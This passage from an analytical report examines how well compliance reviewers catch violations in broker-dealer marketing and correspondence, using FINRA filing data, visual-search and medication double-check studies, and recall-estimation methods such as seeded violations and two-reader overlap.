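| Medium and distribution | Private chat, public page or reused answer | Yes, from system logs |
| Past problems | Error rates by topic, type of request and model version | Only where someone has checked earlier answers |

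Two of these factors need adapting. Nearly every chatbot answer responds to one person's question, so a router that treated all such answers as tailored would flag almost everything. It would do better to look for answers that draw on the customer's finances. An answer can also describe performance without giving a figure, as in "this fund has comfortably beaten savings accounts", and a search for percentages would miss it.

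Past errors are an especially unreliable guide to what needs review. A topic can have no recorded errors because the model handles it well or because nobody has checked. If the company reviews only topics with known errors, it will keep finding errors there and learn nothing about the others. A new model version may also make different mistakes, which can make the old record misleading.

Software eases the difficulty that Collins raised, because a fast classifier can read every answer and pass only the riskier ones to a slower critic or a person. But the critic or person can't catch violations that the classifier doesn't pass on. Suppose again that a batch of 1,000 items has 50 violations and the reviewer has 80% recall. If the classifier sends 200 items for review, including 35 of the violations, the reviewer catches 28, and the 15 violations that the classifier missed go out unread. The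 system's recall is 28 out of 50, or 56%, although a test of the reviewer alone would still give 80%.

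## How pre-use approval works and what makes a second check effective

FINRA's rule requires a principal's approval and a record of it, but the firm decides what the writer submits, what the principal checks and how much time the principal has to review it.

### From draft to approval

If Quillmere's marketing team submits the specimen advertisement, the principal will need evidence from outside the text to find most of its violations. The rule requires firms to keep a copy of any fund ranking or performance comparison they use, but a firm that wants a source for every figure has to ask its writers for one. It could refuse to start a review until the writers supply these sources.

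The source also has to be independent of the draft. If the writer typed the wrong return into a spreadsheet and copied it into the advertisement, a principal who checks the advertisement against the spreadsheet will miss the error.

The principal's registration must cover the product. According to FINRA's FAQ, for example, a principal registered for investment company and variable contract products, such as mutual funds and variable annuities, may not approve material about a business development company, because such a company, which invests in smaller businesses, is not a registered investment company. Supervisory analysts, who specialize in approving research, may sign off on some research-related material, but under the rules FINRA announced in 2012 they sometimes need technical expertise in the product area. These requirements match reviewers to types of product but do not ensure that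 the person approving Quillmere's advertisement has read the fund's prospectus.

Time pressure is another weak point. A marketing team facing a newspaper's print deadline has reason to press for a quick answer, and a principal who works for the same business may find it hard to refuse. Independent Investment Bankers, the broker-dealer that publicizes its review times, presents an hour or less as good service. Public sources do not show how many more violations principals miss when they hurry.

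After reading the draft, the principal approves it, rejects it or returns it with comments. Revision creates its own risks. If the principal asks only for the missing box and the writer adds it, the negative ten-year return in the box will conflict with the claim about nine good years. A principal who rereads the whole page will probably notice the conflict, but one who only checks that the writer followed the comment may not. A principal who supplies a replacement sentence has become one of its authors, so ideally someone else should check it.

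A firm can use an item without its own principal's approval if another firm has already filed the same item and FINRA has replied that it appears consistent with the standards. The firm relying on that reply must not materially alter the item and must follow any conditions in FINRA's letter. This saves a lot of repeated review when many brokers sell the same fund. But if FINRA's analyst missed a violation, every firm that relies on the letter will repeat it, because none of their principals has to review the item.

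### Changes after approval

An approval covers only the version the principal read. FINRA's filing rules address this most directly for video. A firm that files a draft or storyboard to meet a filing requirement for a television or video advertisement must also file the finished film within 10 business days of first use.

For most other edits, FINRA's guidance covers when a firm must refile an item. A firm does not have to refile because it changed the color scheme, substituted a fund's new name, adapted a web page for phones or added the ten-year return that SEC rules require once a fund is old enough. This guidance does not settle when the firm's own principal must approve the new version.

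A firm that used the same list to decide which changes need re-approval would leave some risky changes unchecked. Updating last year's return in a previously filed template requires no new filing, but someone making that edit could type 5.8% instead of 4.8%. Adapting a page for phones could push the risk warning off the first screen and leave the claim about nine good years at the top. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) lists failures to disclose risks clearly and prominently among the problems it found in firms' mobile apps.

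Software can compare the published version with the approved one and flag every difference, but someone still has to decide which differences matter. A cautious firm would send any change to the wording, the figures or the placement of a risk disclosure back to the principal.

An item can also become misleading even if nobody edits it. If the fund had bought its taxable bonds after the approval date, line 4 of the specimen would have been true when it was approved. Rule 2210 sets no expiry date for an approval, so a firm that wants one has to set its own. A fixed period such as a year is easy to administer, but it works better alongside triggers such as a new prospectus, a change in holdings or a new quarter's returns.

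### What the record shows

For each item, the firm records its use, its approval and the sources of its charts and tables. If no principal approved the item before use, the firm must record the name of the person who prepared or distributed it. When the firm files an item, it also gives FINRA the approving principal's title and registration number.

Firms must keep these records for at least three years. An electronic system must either prevent anyone from overwriting or erasing them, or keep an audit trail. FINRA suggests that firms test outside record-keeping companies by simulating an examination and asking for particular records. It also reports that some firms failed to keep the posts influencers made on their behalf, which means an examiner can't compare those posts with the approved text.

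With complete records, an examiner can find an advertisement that nobody approved or that the firm used before the approval date. The examiner will learn much less about how well the principal read an advertisement. The rule does not require the firm to record which documents the principal consulted, what objections they raised or why they accepted the final version, so a careless approval of Quillmere's advertisement would leave the same required record as a careful one.

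Some firms think they already keep too many records. In *Supporting Modern Member Workplaces*, a letter to FINRA, Fidelity Investments' general counsel complains about the SEC's requirement that firms retain communications relating to their "business as such" (Braceras, 2025). Braceras argues that because regulators have not explained the phrase, many firms keep everything, which is expensive and slows their response when examiners ask for something specific. The complaint about volume is fair, but a two-sentence note of the principal's reasons would add little, and it would be more useful for judging the review than most of the records firms already keep.

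### Approval by another firm in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, the reviewer can work for a different company from the author. Under section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business that is not authorized to provide financial services generally may promote investments only if an authorized firm has approved the promotion or an exemption applies.

Any authorized firm could give that approval until February 7, 2024. Since then, a firm has needed specific permission from the FCA to approve promotions for unauthorized businesses. Exceptions include promotions by companies in the firm's own group and by its appointed representatives, whose regulated activities it is already responsible for. The FCA considers whether an applicant has the expertise to judge the promotions it wants to approve, and can limit the permission to certain types of investment. An approver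 that learns a promotion no longer complies must withdraw its approval and tell anyone it knows is relying on it.

An approver at a separate firm does not report to the author's managers, but faces a different pressure because the author usually chooses and pays the approver and can take its business elsewhere after a refusal. The approver also knows less about the product at first and depends on the client for most of the facts. A principal at Quillmere could open the performance file, while an outside approver would have to know to ask for it. The 2024 permission mainly addresses a lack of expertise and does not remove the dependence on fees.

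### Why readers miss rare errors

Few controlled studies have measured principals, so the best evidence comes from people who do comparable checking. Much of it is about visual search, in which someone looks for a target in a picture. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes work by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

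Even experts miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer did not become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases showed cancer. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the later session.

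Principals also spend much of their time on acceptable material, although violations are probably much more common in marketing than cancers are in screening. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. FINRA's analysts found problems in 10% of the items firms filed after first use, all of which principals had already approved. A particular kind of violation can still be rare. If 10% of drafts contain a violation and a tenth of those violations are product-terms errors, a principal will see about one such error in every 100 drafts.

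In most of these search experiments, people know what the target looks like and answer within seconds. A principal, by contrast, may spend much of an hour on a brochure, and a brochure that is misleading as a whole has no single feature to look for. The experiments are a reason to expect principals to miss a larger share of violations as violations become rarer, but they aren't a basis for estimating how large that share is.

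Mind wandering may explain much of why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a T among Ls. The target appeared on 10% of trials for some and 50% for others. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. However, it doesn't explain how long people took to report that there was no target. They took longer when their minds wandered, but those who rarely saw targets were generally faster.

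The obvious remedies for missing rare targets have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

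A newer version of that remedy looks better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a T that appeared on 10% of 250 trials. In another block, each student repeated the task with 50 extra trials, either mixed in or grouped in the middle, and learned the right answer after each extra trial. The students found more of the real targets in that block, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

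Later experiments explained why, which matters for marketing review. When people searched for two targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking suggested that the extra trials drew people's attention to items that resembled the frequently planted target, without making them inspect more of the picture.

Airport screening software projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and notifies the screener afterward. Seeded violations in a marketing queue could likewise sharpen principals' attention while measuring it. But a firm that plants only advertisements with missing boxes may teach its principals to look mainly for missing boxes. Seeding may also improve recall while it lasts, so a firm that seeds its queue for a month and then stops should not assume that the recall it measured will last.

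*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each mammogram. Becker and colleagues compared planted targets with one person searching unaided, so the two results do not contradict each other. The 2016 result suggests that a firm able to afford a second reader should not replace that reader with planted violations.

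### Independent and primed double checks

Researchers dispute whether a second person helps. Becker and colleagues cite one visual-search experiment in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. Hospital research suggests that the benefit depends largely on what the second person knows beforehand.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer, and primed if the second nurse already knows it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in a hospital. Policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Of these checks, 36 were independent, 3,296 were primed,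 and 231 were incomplete or did not happen.

Where policy required a double check, the odds of an error were only 11% lower when nurses did one, a difference well within the range of chance. When nurses double-checked a dose that did not require it, errors were less likely, perhaps because they chose to check when they were already being careful. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well those work, but it does show how easily required double checks become checks that aren't independent.

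A smaller experiment was more favorable to double checks. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulated emergency and randomly assigned nurses to a single or a double check. All the double-checking pairs noticed that they had the wrong vial, compared with 54% in the single-check group. In the double-check group, 33% caught the wrong dose, which they could find only by calculating from the patient's weight, compared with 9% in the single-check group. The trial had 43 pairs of nurses, so the difference for the wrong dose could be due to chance.

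The two studies can both be right, because the trial tested nurses in a short simulation with serious planted errors, while the hospital study observed them repeating a familiar routine on busy wards. Marketing approval is more like the ward routine. The trial's two errors also resemble two kinds of marketing violation. The wrong vial is like a missing box, because the evidence is in plain view. The wrong dose, which two-thirds of the pairs missed, is more like the tax error in line 4.

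The comparison with nurses is limited because two nurses can usually calculate the right dose separately, while a principal has to start from the writer's text. The principal can still work partly independently, for example by reading the prospectus and yearly returns and noting the main risks before opening the advertisement. A principal who is told that "legal has already cleared this" is more likely to do a primed check.

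### When qualified readers disagree

Independent readers can also disagree because they understand the standard differently. Some of the best evidence comes from lawyers who sort documents for lawsuits and investigations. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) used a collection that lawyers had already reviewed for the US Justice Department's inquiry into Verizon's purchase of the phone company MCI. Two new teams decided which documents in a sample of 5,000 the government's request covered.

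The new teams agreed on about 70% of the documents, but mostly because neither team had selected them. Of the documents that at least one new team selected, both selected only 28%. The overlap between each new team and the original reviewers was about 16%.

A small example shows why the two measures differ so much. Two principals read the same 100 brochures and flag 20 each, but only nine brochures are flagged by both. They agree on those nine and on the 69 that both pass, so their overall agreement is 78%. Between them they flag 31 brochures, and the nine they both flag are only 29% of those.

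This study is the closest of these to marketing review because trained professionals applied a written description to business documents. But they judged whether documents were relevant to a legal request, and principals judging whether a text misleads investors might agree more or less often. Disagreement may also be a problem in FINRA's own reviews. Before FINRA's 2026 proposal, commenters raised the consistency of the Advertising Regulation Department's review process, among other topics.

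If qualified readers disagree this much, a firm can't measure one principal's recall by treating another's verdicts as the truth. Seeded violations avoid this problem if the firm can prove the error it plants, such as a wrong return. Material that misleads through its overall impression is harder to seed, because someone has to judge that the impression is false. For this material, a firm could have several principals review the same items separately, discuss their disagreements, and add the resolved cases to its written standard as examples.

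### The conditions for an effective second check

The approval rules and the studies suggest that four conditions matter for any second reader, human or machine. The principal and the FINRA analyst each meet them only partly.

| Condition | Principal | FINRA analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Works for the firm that wrote the item | Works outside the firm, but the filing names the principal who approved the item |
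| Access to evidence | Can ask for anything the firm holds | Starts with the filed item and any data the rule requires with it |
| Written reasons | The rule requires only a name and a date | The review letter gives the basis for any finding that the item does not comply |
| Authority to stop release | Can refuse approval before use | Usually reads the item after the firm has started using it |

**Independence** covers both judgment and interests. The second reviewer should form a view before learning what the first decided, and the second reviewer's pay and prospects should not depend on the author's sales. Suppose again that the first reviewer misses ten of 50 violations. A second reviewer who catches 80% of those ten leaves two, while one who shares most of the first reviewer's blind spots and catches only two leaves eight. Two AI critics can share errors in the same way. In the worst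 case there is no second reviewer, as when principals reviewed their own messages.

**Access to evidence** matters most for catching errors about facts and product terms. The second reader should check claims against the prospectus and performance data, not the author's or first reader's summary. Otherwise both readers may approve a false claim because it matches the same mistaken summary. The support for this condition comes more from reasoning about these errors than from experiments.

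**A reasoned written finding** requires the reader to say what is wrong and lets other people check that judgment. For line 4, a useful finding would quote the claim that the fund's income is free from federal income tax, cite the prospectus and the current holdings, and state that part of the income is taxable. The writer could then correct the line or show that the reader had misread the holdings. FINRA now lets firms upload a revised version for review without another filing fee, so the same department can check whether the revision addresses its finding. Written reasons can be wrong, and Notice 26-14 asks firms whether they find FINRA's letters "useful, accurate and material."

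Firms should ask readers for reasons when they approve an item as well as when they reject one. An auditor learns more from "I compared the 4.8% return with the performance file" than from a signature. Principals may paste in stock phrases if they have to write a long explanation for every routine item, so a firm could limit this requirement to performance claims, tax claims and complex products.

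A correct finding protects people only if the reviewer has the authority to stop release. A principal has this authority by default, but FINRA's varies. A firm must hold back material on security futures, or material containing fund rankings or comparisons it devised itself, until it has made the changes FINRA specifies. New firms must file material at least 10 business days before use, but that provision doesn't expressly require them to wait for FINRA's response. In 2025, FINRA staff took an average of 17 business days to review material filed before first use, so a new firm that filed 10 business days ahead and published on schedule could do so before hearing back.

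FINRA can require a firm that has departed from the standards to file all its communications, or those about certain products, at least 10 business days before use. The requirement takes effect 21 calendar days after FINRA serves notice, and the firm may ask for a hearing in that time.

A reviewer who can block release can become too cautious. A principal who is blamed for every violation that gets through, but never for needless delays, has good reason to reject anything doubtful. A firm should therefore track how many compliant items its reviewers block as well as how many violations they catch.

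## How often approved material fails a second reading

FINRA's filing review is the largest public test of pre-use approval. A principal must approve an item before the firm files it, so every violation an analyst correctly finds is one the principal failed to stop.

### FINRA's filing data for 2023 to 2025

In Notice 26-14, FINRA published results for the retail communications that 593 firms had to file over those three years, excluding voluntary filings.

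| Material | Filings | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| Everything filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Everything filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| Filed before first use by firms in their first year | 1,295 | 889, or 69% |
| Filed before first use because of fund rankings or comparisons the firm published itself | 1,315 | 176, or 13% |

FINRA objected to about 17,000 items that firms had already begun using, or ten percent of those filed after first use.

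Material filed before use failed more than twice as often as material filed afterward, but new firms explain the difference. They made 29% of the filings before first use and accounted for about four fifths of the failures in that group (889 of roughly 1,080). About 190 of the remaining 3,206 filings failed, a rate of 6%, which is lower than the rate for material filed after use.

The first-year filings and the rankings may overlap, since a new firm can also publish a fund ranking, and FINRA doesn't say how it counted such items. If they don't overlap, only about 15 of the other 1,900 or so filings made before first use failed, or less than 1%. A rate that low suggests the groups do overlap or those other filings were unusually simple.

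FINRA calls the 13% failure rate for rankings and comparisons relatively low, and uses it to support letting firms file them after use. It compares that rate with the 24% for all material filed before use, but new firms push that figure up. A fairer comparison is with ordinary fund material filed after use, where 14,479 of 150,295 items failed, just under 10%. Rankings and comparisons fail about 40% more often than that.

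The 69% rate for new firms has more than one possible cause. Their principals may be inexperienced, but new firms must also file everything they distribute widely, including web pages, while older firms mostly file material about particular products. The rate also covers only the 153 firms that filed anything, out of the 339 that joined FINRA during the period. Their first filing came an average of 111 business days after they joined. FINRA doesn't report how many of the other 186 had nothing to file and how many should have filed and didn't.

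### What the 10% covers

FINRA counts a filing as noncompliant if it is "not fully compliant", whether the violation is substantive or technical. A required disclosure in too small a font would count the same as a claim that hides a 22% loss. Analysts commonly object to false or misleading language, weak risk disclosure and the way firms present performance, but FINRA gives no breakdown, so it isn't possible to tell from the data how many of the 17,000 items had the subtle violations that matter most here.

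The rate also describes a narrow part of the industry. Fund material made up 87% of the filings after first use. Firms filed an average of 299 items each over the three years, but the median was eight, so the half of firms that filed least supplied at most about 1.3% of the total. The 10% mostly reflects a few hundred busy firms, many of them presumably fund distributors with experienced review departments. The typical small firm's rate could be much higher or lower with little effect on the overall rate.

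FINRA has become much faster at these reviews. In 2023, a quarter of the reviews of material filed after use took 51 business days or more. By 2025, that threshold had fallen to 19 days. The median for material filed before use fell from 34 business days to 13. These times include waiting in the queue, so they don't show how long an analyst spends reading. FINRA reports noncompliance only for the three years combined, so outsiders can't check whether the faster reviews found fewer violations.

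### How reliable FINRA's analysts are

FINRA's analysts make mistakes too. *Mutual Fund Advertising* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes their work in detail. GAO found that about 25 analysts were each reviewing 250 to 300 pieces a month. That is 12 to 14 pieces per working day, or 35 to 40 minutes each if the analyst did nothing else. GAO estimated that advertisements with performance information had an average of 31 sentences of disclosure; one had 102.

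The analysts checked for required disclosures, looked for promissory language and misleading images, and verified fund rankings and ratings. They did not recalculate performance figures. FINRA officials told GAO that they relied on the firms' numbers because firms also had to submit them to the SEC. If analysts still work this way, they would probably notice that the Quillmere advertisement lacks its box but accept the false 5.8% return. In that case, the 10% rate is especially likely to understate factual errors.

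Failure rates were higher in the past. From 2006 through 2010, about 14% of materials needed revision and FINRA rejected less than 1% outright, according to FINRA data cited by GAO. InvestmentNews' *NASD* gives an older figure. Officials at the National Association of Securities Dealers, which became FINRA in 2007, said they sent back at least a third of the advertisements they saw, mainly because firms had left out material information, usually about risk. That third apparently excluded advertisements needing only minor changes, whereas today's 10% includes technical violations, so the improvement may be larger than it looks.

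The principals may not be responsible for the improvement. Marketing teams may write cleaner drafts after years of reading FINRA's letters. The mix of filings has probably changed, and analysts may have become more lenient.

Firms have also complained that the analysts are inconsistent. In 2011, GAO found that FINRA announced some new interpretations of its rules in comments on individual filings, so an identical advertisement could pass one year and fail the next. Only firms that filed new advertisements learned of the changes, while others could keep using approved advertisements that no longer met the standard. According to GAO, FINRA has since said that it will promptly publish significant new interpretations. Firms were still raising concerns about consistency before the 2026 proposal.

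Some of the feedback is favorable. A letter published by IDC, a group for mutual fund directors, called FINRA's overall performance "commendable" but asked for more consistent and timely reviews. Capital Client Group (2025), which distributes the American Funds, also described its experience with the review process as positive.

According to Capital Client Group, firms often correct an item after FINRA comments on it and file it again to get a "clean" letter. If FINRA counts the corrected version as another required filing, the failure rate drops. For example, 11 failures among 100 items would become 11 among 111 filings, or just under 10%.

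Analysts' errors can push the rate up or down. Suppose 150 of 1,000 filed items contain a violation. An analyst who finds 60% of them and wrongly faults 1% of the compliant items will object to about 99 items. If only 70 items contain a violation, an analyst who finds 90% of them and wrongly faults 4% of the rest will object to about 100. FINRA would report a failure rate of about 10% in both cases, although the true escape rate is 15% in the first and 7% in the second.

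Investors' complaints don't show which is right. Between November 2009 and April 2011, the SEC and FINRA received over 50,000 complaints and inquiries. GAO concluded that only three appeared to involve misleading fund advertisements, and took this as a sign that investors weren't encountering them. But someone misled by an omission usually doesn't know what was left out. FINRA's analysts were also asking for changes to about one item in seven over much of that period.

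### The crypto sweep

FINRA found a far higher failure rate when it targeted one risky product, crypto assets. In November 2022, it began a sweep (an examination of one issue across several firms) of firms that actively marketed crypto assets to retail customers. It reviewed over 500 communications and found potential substantive violations of Rule 2210 in about 70% of them (FINRA, 2024).

Some of the communications falsely stated or implied that crypto assets worked like cash. Others misled readers about whether the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers' cash and securities when a brokerage fails, would cover their crypto. Firms also failed to make clear that an affiliate or another company, not the broker-dealer, was offering the crypto. To catch these problems, a reader needs to know who is selling the product and which protections apply, so many of them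 resemble the product-terms error in line 4 of the Quillmere advertisement.

The 70% applies to the communications FINRA reviewed, not to securities marketing in general or even to all crypto marketing. FINRA chose the firms because of what they sold and how actively they advertised it. It also said in its announcement that a handful of them had distributed most of the communications with potential violations. Suppose five firms supplied 400 of 500 items, and 80% of those were faulty. The overall failure rate would be 70% even if only 30% of the other firms' items were faulty.

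The sweep also used a different measure from the filing data. It counted only substantive violations, not technical faults, but these were "potential" violations that FINRA staff had identified and not yet proved. FINRA closed the sweep in December 2025 after four formal enforcement actions. It did not report how many of the communications a principal had approved, so the 70% can't be read as the principals' failure rate.

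Still, the sweep is a reason not to apply the 10% to material that firms don't file. An established firm generally doesn't have to file a crypto ad unless the ad also promotes a fund or another product on FINRA's list. Most crypto ads would therefore never reach the filing review, and its figures would not include their faults.

### Why an escape rate does not reveal recall

Even if FINRA's analysts never made a mistake, their findings would not show what share of violations principals catch. Let *d* be the share of drafts that contain a violation and *r* the principal's recall. If the firm corrects every faulty draft the principal catches and then files it, the share of filed items that still contain a violation is:

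**escape rate = d × (1 − r)**

If 20% of drafts contain a violation and the principal catches half of them, the escape rate is 10%. The rate is also 10% if 50% of drafts contain a violation and the principal catches 80% of them. FINRA's data would look the same for both principals, even though the first misses a larger share of the faulty drafts.

Rearranging the equation gives *r* = 1 − (escape rate ÷ *d*). If the escape rate is 10%, *d* can be as low as 10%, meaning the principal caught no faulty drafts, or as high as 100%, meaning the principal caught 90% of them. Without knowing how many drafts were faulty, we can conclude only that recall was between zero and 90%.

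The equation is more informative about new firms. Their escape rate was 69%, so their principals' recall was at most 31%, even if every draft contained a violation. This limit assumes that FINRA's findings were right and that firms corrected and filed the drafts their principals objected to. If firms threw those drafts away instead, the filings would not include the principals' successes, and recall could have been much higher.

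The limit also applies to whole items. If a principal fixes four faults on a web page but misses a fifth, FINRA will still count the page as noncompliant, even though it is considerably better. Recall would be higher if each violation were counted separately.

A firm could narrow the range by logging the faulty drafts its principals correct. Suppose it files 1,000 items and FINRA faults 100 of them. If principals corrected another 100 before filing, they caught 100 of 200 known faulty drafts, or 50%. If they corrected 400, they caught 400 of 500, or 80%. The log would take little work to keep, but the calculation counts anything that both the principal and FINRA missed as compliant.

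### Measuring recall with seeded violations

A tester who seeds material with violations knows how many there are to find. The fictitious weapons in airport X-rays are seeds of this kind, as were the cancer cases that researchers added to the breast-screening clinic's work.

The radiologists caught 70% of those cancers in the clinic but 88% in the later session, where cancer was common. A firm that tests its principals on a batch full of bad advertisements could likewise overestimate the share they catch in everyday review. It should mix a few planted bad advertisements into the normal queue and avoid telling principals when to expect them.

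The tester can make a seed by changing one thing in a compliant advertisement, such as a return, a required box or a sentence about a loss. The unchanged original can go to a different principal, and if that principal flags it, the firm has found a possible false alarm. Past FINRA letters are a good source of ideas because they describe violations that a principal missed, although they include only those that FINRA's analysts can see. The firm's software must block every seeded item from publication, whatever the principal decides.

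Suppose a firm seeds 20 violations of each kind.

| Kind | Seeded | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing item | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Factual error | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Misleading whole | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Product-terms error | 20 | 6 | 30% |

The principal caught 50 of the 80 seeded violations, or about 63%, but this figure depends on the firm's decision to seed equal numbers of each kind. If 70% of the violations in its real drafts are missing items and the other three kinds make up 10% each, the principal will catch about 82% of them. If misleading wholes and product-terms errors make up 40% each and the other two kinds 10% each, the principal will catch about 48%. The firm therefore needs to estimate its real mix of violations as well as the principal's recall for each kind, and the recall estimates are rough because each is based on only 20 seeds.

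No one appears to have published results from seeded tests of either principals or FINRA's analysts. FINRA could run such a test on its own department without changing its rules.

### Estimating recall from two independent readers

Seeding measures only the violations that the tester thought of. Another method uses the violations already in the drafts. Two people read the same drafts separately, and the overlap between their findings indicates how many violations both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

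Suppose the first reader finds 40 violations and the second finds 30, with 24 in common. The first reader found 24 of the second reader's 30, which suggests a recall of 80%. The second found 24 of the first reader's 40, which suggests a recall of 60%. If 40 violations are 80% of the total, there are 50 altogether. The general formula is:

**estimated total = (first reader's finds × second reader's finds) ÷ finds in common**

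One reader found 40 violations and the other found 30, with 24 in common, so the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50. Together they found 46 different violations, which leaves an estimated four that both missed.

This works only if one reader is no more likely to find a violation when the other has also found it. That assumption fails when the readers share blind spots. Suppose the drafts also contain 30 product-terms errors that neither reader can recognize, because neither has read the prospectus. The true total is then 80, and the readers' true recalls are 50% and about 38%. But both readers still find the same violations, with the same overlap, so the formula still gives a total of 50 and recalls of 80% and 60%.

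The estimate can be badly wrong even if each reader has some chance of finding every violation. For example, the material might contain 50 easy violations, of which each reader finds 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each reader would then find 50 of the 100. They would have about 41 in common, nearly all of them easy, and the formula would give a total of about 61. Each reader's recall would therefore appear to be 82% instead of 50%.

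The formula can also err in the other direction. If one reader concentrates on tax claims and the other on performance, they will have few findings in common, and the formula will make both look worse than they are. False alarms have a similar effect. If the second reader in the first example also wrongly flagged six compliant passages, that reader's list would grow from 30 to 36 and the estimated total from 50 to 60. Someone has to check each finding before applying the formula, especially if the readers disagree as often as the lawyers in the Verizon study did.

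The principal and the FINRA analyst can't serve as the two readers under the current system. The analyst sees an item only after the firm has corrected whatever the principal caught, so the analyst can't find the same violations. To use this method, a firm has to give both readers the original draft and, where possible, different evidence to check it against.

A firm can check for shared blind spots by combining the two methods. For example, one reader might miss 10 of 50 seeded violations and the other might miss 20. If their misses are unrelated, about four violations should escape both readers. If nine do, the readers share a blind spot, and an estimate based on the overlap in what they catch will overstate their recall.

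## Sampling and keyword searches after use

In its filing review, FINRA checks advertising that a principal has already approved. Most of what brokers write to customers never gets that approval, and firms don't have to file it. Firms check emails, chat messages and interactive posts mostly after they are sent, by reading a sample and searching for suspicious words. If FINRA adopts its 2026 proposal, firms could check much of their advertising this way too.

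### The duty to review correspondence

FINRA's predecessors once required firms to review all correspondence about soliciting or carrying out securities trades. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007), they dropped that requirement in 1998 because email had made it hard to meet.

Rule 3110 now requires a firm to have procedures for reviewing correspondence and internal messages about its securities business. The reviews must identify customer complaints, instructions, money and securities, and any subject that other rules require the firm to review. The firm decides how much else to read according to risk. If some correspondence goes out unreviewed, the firm has the same training and follow-up duties as for institutional communications.

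A principal is responsible for these reviews but can delegate the reading to unregistered staff. FINRA expects those staff to have enough training and a set procedure for escalating problems. The firm must also be able to review communications in every language in which it does business with the public. If a reviewer doesn't know the language of an email, someone other than its author or recipient must interpret it.

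For each review, the firm records who read the message, which message it was, the date, and what the firm did about any significant regulatory issue. FINRA says that merely opening a message is not a sufficient review. But as with pre-use approval, a reader who finds no issue doesn't have to explain why.

Software can also review messages. Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014), a message that triggers no alert can count as reviewed, even if no person has read it, if the system logs that it scanned the message. The supervisor is then responsible for any serious flaw in the search criteria. A firm doesn't have to read every alert either, provided its procedures explain which ones it skips and why.

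The volume of messages makes some form of sampling or keyword search unavoidable. In SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), a small informal survey, large firms reported keeping 28 million communications on a typical weekday. Reading a 1% sample, or 280,000 messages, at one minute each would take nearly 600 people a full working day.

### What a random sample can detect

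FINRA sets no minimum percentage for a random sample but requires the amount to be reasonable for the firm's circumstances. A percentage is a poor guide because the chance of finding a problem depends mainly on how many messages someone reads. If 1% of messages contain a violation, a 1% sample of 2,000 messages is 20, and a reader who catches every violation they see has an 18% chance of finding at least one. A 1% sample of 100,000 messages is 1,000, and the same reader is almost certain to find one.

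Let *p* be the share of messages with a violation, *r* the reader's recall and *n* the number of messages in the sample. Each message has a chance *pr* of containing a violation that the reader notices. The chance of getting through all *n* messages without noticing any is (1 − *pr*)ⁿ, so:

**chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ**

The table shows the results when 1% of messages contain a violation.

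| Reader's recall | Chance that a sample of 300 exposes the problem | Messages needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 80% | 91% | 373 |
| 30% | 59% | 998 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

The last row is a realistic case. If Quillmere's brokers keep telling customers that the municipal bond fund's income is free from federal income tax, a reader who doesn't know about the taxable bonds will pass every one of those emails, however large the sample.

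The formula also assumes that the reader's misses are unrelated to one another. Suppose a firm has one reader who catches 60% of violations and another who catches none, and it gives the whole sample of 300 messages to one of them at random. Their average recall is 30%, for which the formula gives a 59% chance of exposing the problem, but the actual chance is 42%. If the firm instead gives each reader 150 messages, the chance is 59%. Splitting a sample between readers is an easy way to guard against violations that one of them consistently misses.

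FINRA (2019) fined Wilson-Davis, a broker-dealer in Salt Lake City, $32,500 for failing to design and enforce a reasonable email review. Fairview's *FINRA Cites “Unreasonable” Email Review* lists a sample of only 100 emails a week among the faults. If 1% of emails contain violations and a reader catches 30% of those in the sample, a weekly sample of 100 has a 26% chance of exposing the problem in any one week, and a 95% chance over ten weeks if the problem lasts that long. The main effect of a small sample may therefore be to delay detection while customers go on receiving the emails.

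FINRA's settlement with Wilson-Davis doesn't help other firms decide how many emails to review. The lawyer Bill Singer complained in *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth* that it doesn't indicate how many more emails the firm should have reviewed.

### What a clean sample shows

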